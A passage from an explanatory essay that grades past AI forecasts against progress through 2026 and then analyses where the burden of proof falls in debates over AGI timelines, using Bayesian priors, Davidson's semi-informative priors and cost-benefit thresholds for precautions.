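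The experts may still have been inaccurate. AI Impacts notes that predictions differ by a century or so, so many must be wrong. Apart from the very oldest, earlier and later predictions are also distributed fairly similarly, which is weak evidence that forecasters weren't learning much from events.

People who volunteer a public prediction may also be unusually optimistic. Donald Michie's survey of computer scientists in the early 1970s suggests that most thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. They were right, but Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted the whole survey as a single prediction. AI researchers as a group were probably more cautious than Simon.

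Sceptics can be overconfident too. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five famous cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field of AI and Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of the field. It concludes that experts are generally overconfident and that predictions of every type should include more uncertainty.

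### The 2022 tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about threats to humanity and nearer-term events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of those 38 were about AI's performance on tests, and AI did better on all four than either group had expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

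| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached silver standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. They scored 28 points out of 42, but experts had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the systems needed days of computing. A year later, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the company's Gemini Deep Think reached gold standard with 35 points. It worked from the ordinary wording of the problems and within the time limit for human contestants.

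An event with a true probability of 2.3% should happen about once in 43 tries, so one surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster is bad. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence. If the four results were independent, the full set would be about 65 times more likely under the experts' probabilities than under the superforecasters'. But faster progress in language models raised scores on all four tests, so the results weren't independent and the experts' true advantage is much smaller.

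The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 600,000, but the actual figure was 10,000. So their errors about AI didn't come from a general habit of underestimating technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. It would have been useless for AI, where scores were rising quickly.

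### Mathematics in 2026

Forecasters were even further off about research mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem was about 2054. A year later, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at only 30%.

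AI solved two Millennium problems within three months in 2026. In September, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges*, Fortune). In October, the company released 377 more mathematical results. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

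The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed it proves exactly that statement, and several separate proof checkers accepted every step.

Humans helped with some of this work. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas OpenAI got most of its 377 results from a single prompt each. Someone who thought AI was unlikely to solve a Millennium problem entirely by itself could therefore discount the Riemann proof, but the panel's question allowed for human help.

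Many of the panellists who gave low probabilities had relied on a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in the 25 years since the prize began. At that rate, the chance of at least one more solution in the next 15 years would be about 45%, whoever found it. This base rate measures how fast people solve these problems. It is a sensible starting point if the solvers stay the same, but the question was about AI, a new kind of solver that was improving every few months.

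A few people expected rapid progress. Todd writes that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted it in July 2025, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". In 2020 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy reasoned that because computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, they should overtake them at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recalls that mathematicians took this for a joke, since it extended a trend from two data points, and says that it now looks conservative. Szegedy's success is weak support for his method, because two points can fit almost any trend and people remember the bold guesses that came true.

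### How far off each group was

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from several groups with about 18 months of AI progress. In his assessment, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd writes that anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well.

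Todd also made forecasts, most of them in August 2025 as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The table also includes two forecasts from *AI 2027* and one that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes to experts surveyed by the institute. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro and SWE-bench Verified test programming.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
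|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026. Experts: 55% by 2027, 75% by 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
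| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| SWE-bench Verified | *AI 2027*: 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |

(The revenue figures are annualised, meaning that they show what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.)

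Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were more optimistic than most of the panel's, but still far too low. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. He did better on time horizons, where his forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 seemed on track in October. His revenue forecast of $225 billion across the leading companies by the end of the year may prove too high.

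He gives two main reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misjudged how scores grow. If one model scores 2% on a benchmark and the next scores 4%, someone who expects each new model to add two points will predict 12% after four more models. If the score keeps doubling instead, it will reach 64%, and the benchmark will be nearly solved.

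Todd's comparison has limits. He chose which forecasts to discuss, and many of the measures rise together, so a single surprise about the pace of AI counts several times. He also has a stake in the result, because he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he published his own errors, and superforecasters were also further off on AI than the experts in the tournament.

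Other forecasts were too high on some measures and too low on others. Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, surveyed 421 people around the end of 2024. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%. But they underestimated the AI companies' total revenue by a factor of about two.

### Forecasts that were too fast

When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027* in February 2026, they found that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Later data raised this to about 75%. At that pace, a development that the scenario places a year ahead takes 16 months. They were grading their own work, but they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet for others to check.

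The website AI Forecast Ledger tracks 11 well-known predictions. In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of them and judged that only one had come true, Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Paul Christiano about Olympiad gold by 2025. The other four were too fast:

- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
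- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years.

These verdicts seem to conflict with Todd's view that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, partly because the Ledger counts a forecast as a miss whether it comes true three months late or 30 years late. Amodei's forecast was a near miss at his own company, where AI's share of approved code passed 80% by May 2026. Musk's was further off, since skilled people still beat AI at many tasks a year after his deadline. The Ledger also selects the most prominent predictions, which are probably more extreme than most.

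Hinton made a claim about AI's ability, but the Ledger graded it by employment. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by about 17% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. That refutes the idea that hospitals would soon stop needing radiologists, but it doesn't show how well AI reads scans, because radiologists do other work and hospitals can use AI to help them.

The companies' own sales forecasts have also been too high at times. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report from October that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion less than previously projected. Outside forecasters had underestimated the leading companies' revenue, so a company's sales can fall short of its own forecast and still exceed what most outsiders expected.

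People who expected slow economic change have been right so far. Todd, like most forecasters, predicted that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that adoption takes much longer than invention. *The Wire* cites a study, reported by Ars Technica, in which AI coding agents produced more code but no more finished software because people couldn't review it fast enough. But Todd predicted little economic effect by now even though he expected fast progress in AI, so the lack of large effects by 2026 is only weak evidence about which side is right about superintelligence.

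### Kokotajlo's scenario for 2026

In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) lists what Kokotajlo got right. Systems that predict text became chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, then agents that work in teams. By 2023, AI earned enough revenue to pay for training runs costing over $100 million. The largest training run of 2024 used around 5 × 10²⁵ operations, about what he had predicted. Chatbots began to talk about their feelings, and companies began to control what the chatbots said.

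He was much less accurate about politics and culture. He expected a surge of AI propaganda, but says it was smaller than he had feared. He thought the internet would split into separate ideological worlds, such as one for a coalition of Christians, but it didn't. He also expected AI to become good at changing people's political views, and now thinks he was probably just wrong.

Nardo finds a similar pattern in *AI 2027*. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but it predicted that China would bring its AI companies and computing power together by mid-2026, and companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot still compete with each other. Nardo thinks the technical forecasts did better because measures of AI progress often follow a straight line on a logarithmic graph, which forecasters can extend. They can't do that for the public's reaction to an AI accident or for negotiations between the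 United States and China.

Kokotajlo's success was partly due to selection, since other people also wrote about AI's future in 2021 and we hear most about the one who did best. Still, he was right about many separate details, which is hard to do by luck. His weaker record on politics also affects how far to trust his dates, because his group's 2027 forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, and whether one happens depends on politics.

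### From benchmarks to superintelligence

A good record on benchmarks is evidence that a forecaster's method works for benchmarks. If the errors run in one direction, they suggest a bias that other people can try to correct. Suppose AI has been reaching milestones in half the time that researchers expected. In 2023 they put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 24 years away, in 2047. Halving that wait gives 2035. But this correction assumes that the HLMI forecast has the same bias as the milestone forecasts, which may not be true. Forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics, slightly overestimated it on SWE-bench and were about right on the economy. HLMI also requires many abilities that these benchmarks don't measure, including physical work.

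The 2022 tournament gives another reason for caution, because the correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their views about long-term risks were all close to zero. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion, with incentives to share good arguments, hardly changed either side's views. The tournament's most relevant question, whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, is still unresolved. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

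Williams, though a sceptic, accepts that the record on capabilities seems to favour people who expect superintelligence soon over many of their critics. But superintelligence hasn't arrived, so the record can't directly show who is right about it.

A failed forecast can still undermine a reason for doubting that AI will reach superintelligence. The argument that it never will because machines can't do original mathematics has been refuted, while the argument based on a lack of data from the physical world has been weakened much less. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) observes that AI has so far overtaken every predicted plateau, which should make people less confident in the next such prediction, though that prediction could rest on a better reason.

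Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that 20 years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium problems. He objects to people who now say this was always going to happen and name a new test. A sceptic can reasonably propose a harder test, because solving these problems doesn't require superintelligence. But the sceptic should also admit that AI passed the old test, and should become less confident as a result.

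The years so far can't confirm that superintelligence will never arrive, though its arrival would refute that claim. Mara, the invented forecaster, gives superintelligence an 8% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 20% chance of never arriving. If 2030 ends without it, she should divide her 20% by the 92% that remains, which raises "never" only to about 22%. She gives a 72% chance of arrival by the end of 2100, so if 2100 ended without it, "never" would rise to about 71%. Simon's failed prediction is therefore strong evidence against confident claims that AI will soon do everything, but only slight evidence that it never will.

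## Where the burden of proof falls

Neither trends nor past forecasts can yet settle whether AI will reach superintelligence, so people on each side often say that the other bears the burden of proof. This can mean that whoever makes a claim should argue for it, that an unlikely claim needs more evidence than a likely one, or that nobody should act on a claim without enough evidence. A person can have a heavy burden in one of these senses and almost none in another.

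### The duty to back up what one asserts

Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, defines a burden of proof in debate as an allocation that sets how strong an argument one side needs to persuade the other. The allocation usually follows the legal maxim "He who asserts must prove", so if both people make claims, both have to argue for them. *A Pragmatic View of the Burden of Proof* (2002) gives the example of two people discussing a train. One thinks it leaves at ten, and the other thinks trains leave at odd hours. Each has a view to defend, even though one of them spoke first.

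Suppose Ana says AI will reach superintelligence by 2035. If Ben replies that he isn't convinced, only Ana bears the burden of proof. If he replies that AI will never reach it, he has made a claim of his own, which is much stronger than denying that it will happen by 2035. He can't support that claim just by pointing out that Ana's arguments are weak.

Walton describes the "argument from ignorance" as a shift from not being committed to a claim to being committed to its opposite. He doesn't think this is always a mistake. If the FBI investigates Bob thoroughly and finds no sign that he is a spy, it can reasonably conclude, at least for now, that he isn't one. Courts also build the shift into their rules, since a jury that isn't sure of a defendant's guilt must acquit. But those rules don't cover forecasts about AI.

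*Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) distinguishes the duty to *give* evidence from the duty to *have* it. If you say that dinosaurs are extinct, nobody needs to ask for your evidence, but if I disagree, they can fairly ask for mine. Asking only the person who disagrees saves time, because we can't argue for everything we say, but it doesn't allow anyone to believe things without evidence. Aijaz and colleagues argue that when people only want to know whether something is true, they need just as good evidence to believe it as to believe its opposite.

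Debaters have a reason to blur this difference. Walton cites the nineteenth-century writer Richard Whately, who compared forgetting to insist on the other side's burden of proof to an army leaving a fort it could easily have defended. This is good advice for winning debates, but if Ana loses because she couldn't prove her date, we still don't know how likely the date is.

### How much evidence it takes to change a probability

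Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, propose measuring arguments by how much they should change a person's degree of belief. This depends on how likely the claim seemed beforehand and on how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes's rule combines the two, and it is simplest to use with odds:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

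A claim with a prior probability of 1% has odds of 1 to 99. If someone then finds evidence that is ten times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, the odds become 10 to 99, or a probability of about 9%. The claim is still probably false, even though the evidence was fairly strong. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would bring the odds to 100 to 99, or a probability of just over 50%.

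We can multiply ratios like this only when the pieces of evidence are independent, and measures of AI progress often rise together.

On this view, the burden of proof is the likelihood ratio needed to get from the prior to the probability a person wants to defend. Going from 1% to 50% takes evidence that is 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, while going from 20% to 50% takes a ratio of only 4. Much of the argument about timelines is about the prior, because people with different priors can agree about all the evidence and still disagree about whether it is enough.

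### Whether transformative AI is an extraordinary claim

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, took up this question in 2021 in *Forecasting transformative AI*, where he considered AI that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He gave such AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. He expected many readers to find this too wild to believe without very good arguments, and said he had first reacted the same way.

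Karnofsky thinks such a reaction usually rests on some simple way of looking at a claim that makes it seem very unlikely. If a founder says their company will be the next Google, we think of the huge number of start-ups that didn't become the next Google. That gives us a prior, and the founder can then try to show what makes this company different. Karnofsky looks for similar priors that would make his own forecast seem unlikely.

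One of them starts from Karnofsky's view that there is a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history. If humanity's future is as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, and only one can be the most important. Karnofsky replies that our time is unusual in ways that have nothing to do with AI. For example, the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history. He also thinks people might well found a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 1,000 centuries, which would give each of those centuries about a one in 1,000 chance of mattering most to it. He accepts that this still leaves a burden of proof. By Bayes's rule, raising the probability from one in 1,000 to 15% takes evidence that is about 180 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Raising it to 30% takes evidence that is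 about 430 times as likely.

But this burden applies to the whole of his conclusion. He gives transformative AI a two-in-three chance this century. If it comes, he gives at least a 50% chance that humans will soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens, he gives at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can build a civilisation that lasts for billions of years. Someone can find the last part incredible and still accept the first, because a forecast that AI will match human researchers needs less evidence than a forecast about the next billion years.

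Another prior comes from economics. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and AI of this kind might raise that to 100% or more. Karnofsky thinks this record is a good reason to doubt dates before 2036. He finds it less persuasive for later dates, because growth has mostly accelerated over the whole of history, and one projection of that pattern gives explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. That projection deserves little weight by itself, because its model doesn't fit the Industrial Revolution well and such projections can fail badly. Thorstad gives the example of a forecast in which population became infinite in 2026.

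Karnofsky also objects to overly general rules, such as refusing to believe, without overwhelming evidence, anyone who says their cause is enormously important. People who follow this rule will usually be right, but if they do live in the most important century, it will lead them to conclude that they don't. This is a fair criticism of a rule that no realistic evidence could overcome, though it doesn't show that the prior should be high.

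### A prior from failed attempts

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried to calculate a prior from as little information about AI as possible. He asks what someone should believe about AI timelines if they had been in isolation since 1956, when the field of AI began, and had heard only how much effort people had put in and that nobody had built AGI. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost.

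The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. Applied to AGI, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the year after 64 failed years, and a 20% chance within 16 years. But it also implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten, which is too high for such an ambitious project.

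Davidson therefore lets people choose the first-year chance, *f*. In the version he prefers, after *n* failed years, the chance of success within the next *m* years is

*m* / (1/*f* + *n* + *m* − 1)

His central choice for *f* is 1/300. With 64 failed years up to 2020 and 16 more to 2036, the chance is 16 / (300 + 64 + 16 − 1), or 16/379, which is about 4%. The result depends heavily on *f*:

| First-year chance | Years needed for an even chance, as seen in 1956 | Chance between 2020 and 2036 |
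|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 20% |
| 1/50 | 49 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 9% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 2,999 | 0.5% |

Davidson thinks a value above 1/50 or below 1/3,000 would be hard to justify. He gets his preferred range, from 1/1,000 to 1/100, by comparing AGI with other kinds of project. For example, he lists 11 ambitious technologies or discoveries that serious scientific fields set out to achieve, and the median took 75 years. He calls all these comparisons fairly weak and accepts that a reasonable person could choose a value at least three times higher or lower.

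With *f* at 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the chance of success in the next year only from 1/300 to 1/364. So the failure of AI researchers since 1956 can't by itself justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5%. In this model, anyone who puts it that low must have thought from the beginning that AGI would probably take many centuries.

Years may also be the wrong measure of effort. Far more people work on AI now than in 1956, with far more computing power, so the coming years will contain a large share of all the effort ever made. When Davidson counts researchers' work instead of years, his central estimate for 2036 rises to 8%, and when he counts computing power, it rises to 15%. Combining the methods, he settles on 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he finds plausible give anything from 1% to 18% by 2036.

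These figures are priors and leave out everything we know about what AI can do. Davidson thought in 2021 that this made his figures too high for the next few years, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. AI systems now do original mathematics and write most of the code at the companies that build them, so leaving out this evidence probably makes near-term figures too low.

In March 2022, Karnofsky used this work in a message to the economist Tyler Cowen, which Marginal Revolution published as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI*. He wrote that such calculations are "basically about rebutting the idea that there's a giant burden of proof here". He couldn't see how anyone could put transformative AI this century much below one in three, and asked those who did to explain why. Davidson's central prior for AGI by 2100 is only 20%, so Karnofsky needed other evidence to reach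 one in three. Evidence that is twice as likely if AGI arrives by 2100 as if it doesn't would be enough.

### The case for putting the burden on believers

The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) disagree in *Making AI Inevitable*. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who think AGI is near and will change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt AI will live up to such expectations. Strong transformationalists consider this future inevitable, while weak ones consider it only likely.

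Fisher and Severini argue that anyone who thinks AGI is on the horizon has to defend three claims:

- Intelligence that isn't biological is possible, and we could recognise it.
- History follows patterns that stay much the same over very long periods.
- Technology will keep improving exponentially.

Fisher and Severini don't think science can prove or disprove any of these three claims, so they see the disagreement as largely philosophical. The strongest transformationalists must also be certain of all three, and Fisher and Severini compare that certainty to faith. They accept that people can defend the weaker versions.

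They are right that needing several claims to hold at once lowers the overall probability. If the three claims are independent and have probabilities of 90%, 70% and 60%, the chance that all are true is about 38%. But this matters only if AGI requires all three. AGI could arrive without anyone agreeing that it had, or after progress had slowed but not stopped.

The claim about history matters for the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose law of accelerating returns stretches back to the Big Bang. Someone who extends METR's time horizon by six doublings doesn't need a view about the Big Bang, but does need a reason to think that those doublings will happen and lead to AGI. That burden is smaller, and evidence can help meet it.

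Fisher and Severini also show that sceptics have made bold claims of their own. The forecaster Theodore Modis argued that Kurzweil had mistaken the middle of an S-shaped curve for endless exponential growth. In 2005 Modis fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%. Use in the United States has since reached about 92%.

Other sceptics decline to forecast at all. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, for example, doubts that long-term predictions of this kind are worth making. Aijaz and colleagues distinguish a person who hasn't formed a view from one who thinks nobody should have a view. The second person is making a claim about what the evidence can support, and so bears the burden of giving reasons for it. Boden could point to the many forecasts that have failed. Those failures are good reasons for wide uncertainty, which is still a kind of forecast,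 since it gives some probability to early dates.

### Extraordinary claims and "never"

Thorstad relies on the popular principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Bayes's rule supports this principle if "extraordinary" means "improbable beforehand", since a claim with a lower prior needs a higher likelihood ratio to reach the same posterior. People sometimes apply the principle to any claim that would have extraordinary consequences or that sounds like science fiction. Those features may be reasons for a low prior, but someone has to show that they are.

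Extraordinary evidence can also look ordinary. Suppose a lottery has ten million tickets and a newspaper reports that number 4,817,203 won. The prior probability of that number winning was one in ten million. If the newspaper misprints the number 1% of the time, and every wrong number is equally likely, the chance that it would print this number when another had won is about one in a billion. The report is therefore about a billion times likelier if 4,817,203 won than if it didn't, so reading one line in the newspaper should make us 99% sure that it won.

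The same rule applies to anyone who says "never", who must show that some barrier permanently blocks every route. The philosopher Bill Lycan, whom Aijaz and colleagues quote, holds that someone who calls a thing impossible when it isn't obviously impossible "owes us an argument". That seems right as a rule of debate, but it doesn't help Ana, because showing that something is possible is much easier than showing that it will happen by 2035.

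The step from "not shown" to "false" should be judged the same way. Hahn and Oaksford discuss a drug that has shown no toxic effects. Say that a laboratory's test detects 90% of toxic drugs and correctly clears 95% of safe ones. A clean result is then good evidence of safety, because it is 9.5 times as likely for a safe drug as for a toxic one (95% against 10%). If the test detected only 10% of toxic drugs, a clean result would be almost as likely for a toxic drug as for a safe one (90% against 95%), so it would be almost no evidence of safety. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" is weak for the same sort of reason. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) conclude that such textbook examples are weak arguments, not invalid ones.

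Only people who expected AGI almost immediately should take its absence so far as strong evidence that it is impossible. Davidson's formula gives a probability of AGI that approaches 100% as the years go on, so he adds a separate probability that AGI is impossible. His central choice is 10%. By the start of 2027, researchers will presumably have had 71 years without success. The chance of that many failures was 81% if AGI is possible and the first-year chance was 1/300, and 100% if AGI is impossible. The ratio is only about 1.2, which raises "impossible" from 10% to 12%. For someone who had started with Laplace's 50% for the first year, the ratio would be 72, and "impossible" would rise to 89%.

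Anyone who believes in AGI can misuse ignorance in a similar way. Lucas and Penrose failed to convince most experts, but AI might still face a barrier that nobody can prove, or one nobody has thought of. The lack of a proof is therefore only modest evidence that no barrier exists.

The next table compares how much evidence several claims would need under the same assumptions. It starts at the beginning of 2027, with a first-year chance of 1/300 and the initial 10% probability for "impossible".

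| Claim | Prior | Ratio needed to reach 50% | Ratio needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2036 | 2.3% | 42 | 380 |
| AGI by the end of 2100 | 15% | 6 | 52 |
| AGI is impossible | 12% | 7 | 65 |
| No AGI by the end of 2036 | 98% | none | none |

A person who denies that AGI will arrive in the next ten years starts with an advantage, and anyone confident that it will arrive by then needs very strong evidence. The sceptic's advantage doesn't extend to "impossible", which has a prior of 12% and needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 65 to reach 90%. "Slowly" also covers claims with very different burdens. "Not within ten years" needs no further evidence on these assumptions, while "not this century, but eventually" has a prior of about 73% and needs some evidence to reach 90%.

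These priors are only a starting point, since they leave out nearly everything of interest and would change with a different first-year chance. Someone who thinks the 2026 AI results in mathematics and programming are ten times likelier if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't would go from 2.3% to 19%. To reach 50%, they would need further, independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of a little over 4. A sceptic who thinks the same results are only twice as likely would go from 2.3% to 4.5%. The two could then argue about the ratio, which is much more useful than arguing about who bears the burden of proof.

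### How much evidence is enough to act

People often have to act before they know what is true. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (Walton and Macagno, 2010) discusses an example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in a property, and B is against it. M will invest only if convinced that it will be profitable. If neither A nor B says anything, M keeps the money, which is what B wanted. A therefore bears what Wigmore called the "risk of nonpersuasion".

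Those who want governments to prepare for superintelligence are usually in A's position, since governments will carry on as before unless someone persuades them. That explains why they have to make the case, but it doesn't show that carrying on as before is safer. Walton notes that doing nothing can be a significant decision, and gives the example of Larry, who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. Larry should treat it as loaded, although he has no evidence that it is.

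In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists face this problem too. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept one, and that decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. We should be surer that a medicine doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". In 2000 Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier choices in research, such as how to classify borderline tumours in rats exposed to a toxic chemical.

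Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let other people decide what to do. This suits timelines, since a timeline is already a set of probabilities. Whoever decides can then compare how bad the two possible mistakes would be.

The calculation is short in the simplest case. Suppose that a precaution costs *C*, and that it avoids a loss of *L* if some event happens but is useless otherwise. If the event has probability *p*, doing without the precaution costs *p* × *L* on average. The precaution is worth buying when *C* is less than that, or in other words when

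*p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose a government could spend $2 billion on ways to oversee data centres that run automated AI research, and expects this to avoid $100 billion in damage if AGI arrives by the end of 2036. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of AGI by then is above 2% (2/100). An official who puts that chance at 10% and a colleague who puts it at 90% should therefore both support it. If the programme had only a 50% chance of working, the threshold would be 4%, and both should still support it.

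Now suppose the government could avoid the same damage by halting AI research for several years, at a cost of $60 billion in lost benefits. The threshold rises to 60%, and only the second official should support the halt. So how much evidence people need before they "take short timelines seriously" depends on what they would do about them.

The same reasoning can justify the high standard of proof in criminal courts. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. An acquittal doesn't mean that the jury thinks the defendant is innocent. Similarly, Aijaz and colleagues argue that a man who needs a ladder to clean some gutters shouldn't climb it without good evidence that it is safe, but he doesn't have to believe that it is unsafe. Likewise, a government can prepare for AGI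 by 2036 without predicting it, and its preparations are not evidence that AGI is coming.

A false alarm also does harm beyond the money spent. Fisher and Severini warn that when companies and governments believe AGI is inevitable, they feel pressure to build it first, so the belief can help bring AGI about. Persuading a government that superintelligence is close may therefore lead to a race instead of a precaution. But Karnofsky warned in his message to Cowen that the transition could be very fast, in which case people who wait until the danger is obvious may have no time to act. Waiting for more evidence makes sense only if that evidence is likely to arrive while the precaution would still work.

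### When the stakes are enormous

The threshold gets lower as the possible loss gets larger, so a serious objection is that the rule would let anybody demand money by describing a terrible enough disaster. Suppose that superintelligence could kill all eight billion people, and that we value each life at $10 million. The loss is then $80 quadrillion, and a precaution that costs $1 billion is worth buying if it has more than one chance in 80 million of preventing that loss. Supporters of almost any speculation could claim odds like that. If someone challenged the odds, they could imagine a larger disaster, perhaps one that also prevents trillions of future lives.

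Some people respond by ignoring very small probabilities. This stops the demands, but any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and people could get around it by splitting one large risk into many small ones.

A better response is to examine the numbers more closely. Hahn and Oaksford consider the argument that a country shouldn't ban automatic weapons because a ban would be the first step towards a communist state. Even someone who dreads communism should find this argument weak, because the ban is so unlikely to lead to communism. The size of a feared loss is no evidence that it will occur. As Karnofsky acknowledges, many people have said that their own cause matters more than any other, and they can't all be right. We should therefore ask whether a particular claim has better support than the rest.

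When probabilities are very small, it is also hard to know whether a precaution helps. The $1 billion programme might have three chances in 100 million of preventing the disaster and two in 100 million of causing it, perhaps because it pushes research into a less careful country. The net benefit would then be one chance in 100 million, which is below the threshold. Nobody can estimate such figures well enough to tell three from two. The same $1 billion could also pay for protection against pandemics or nuclear war, where the chance of preventing a disaster is easier to estimate and may be much larger.

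How far the objection applies to superintelligence depends on how probable superintelligence is. Erdil, who argued against high confidence in rapid self-improvement, still gave a software-only singularity a 10–20% chance within three years. At that probability, the case for inexpensive precautions doesn't need astronomical stakes, as the $2 billion programme shows. Someone who puts the probability at one in a billion can reasonably reject even those precautions, but that is a very confident forecast. To reach it from the 2.3% prior for AGI by 2036 in the table above, they would need evidence more than 20 million times as likely if AGI won't arrive by then as if it will.

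## What someone who disagrees with the experts owes

Most officials will ask experts for a probability of AGI rather than estimate it themselves. Anyone who gives those officials a very different figure will have to explain what the experts have missed. How thorough the explanation must be depends on who the experts are, how well they are likely to forecast, and how much they agree.

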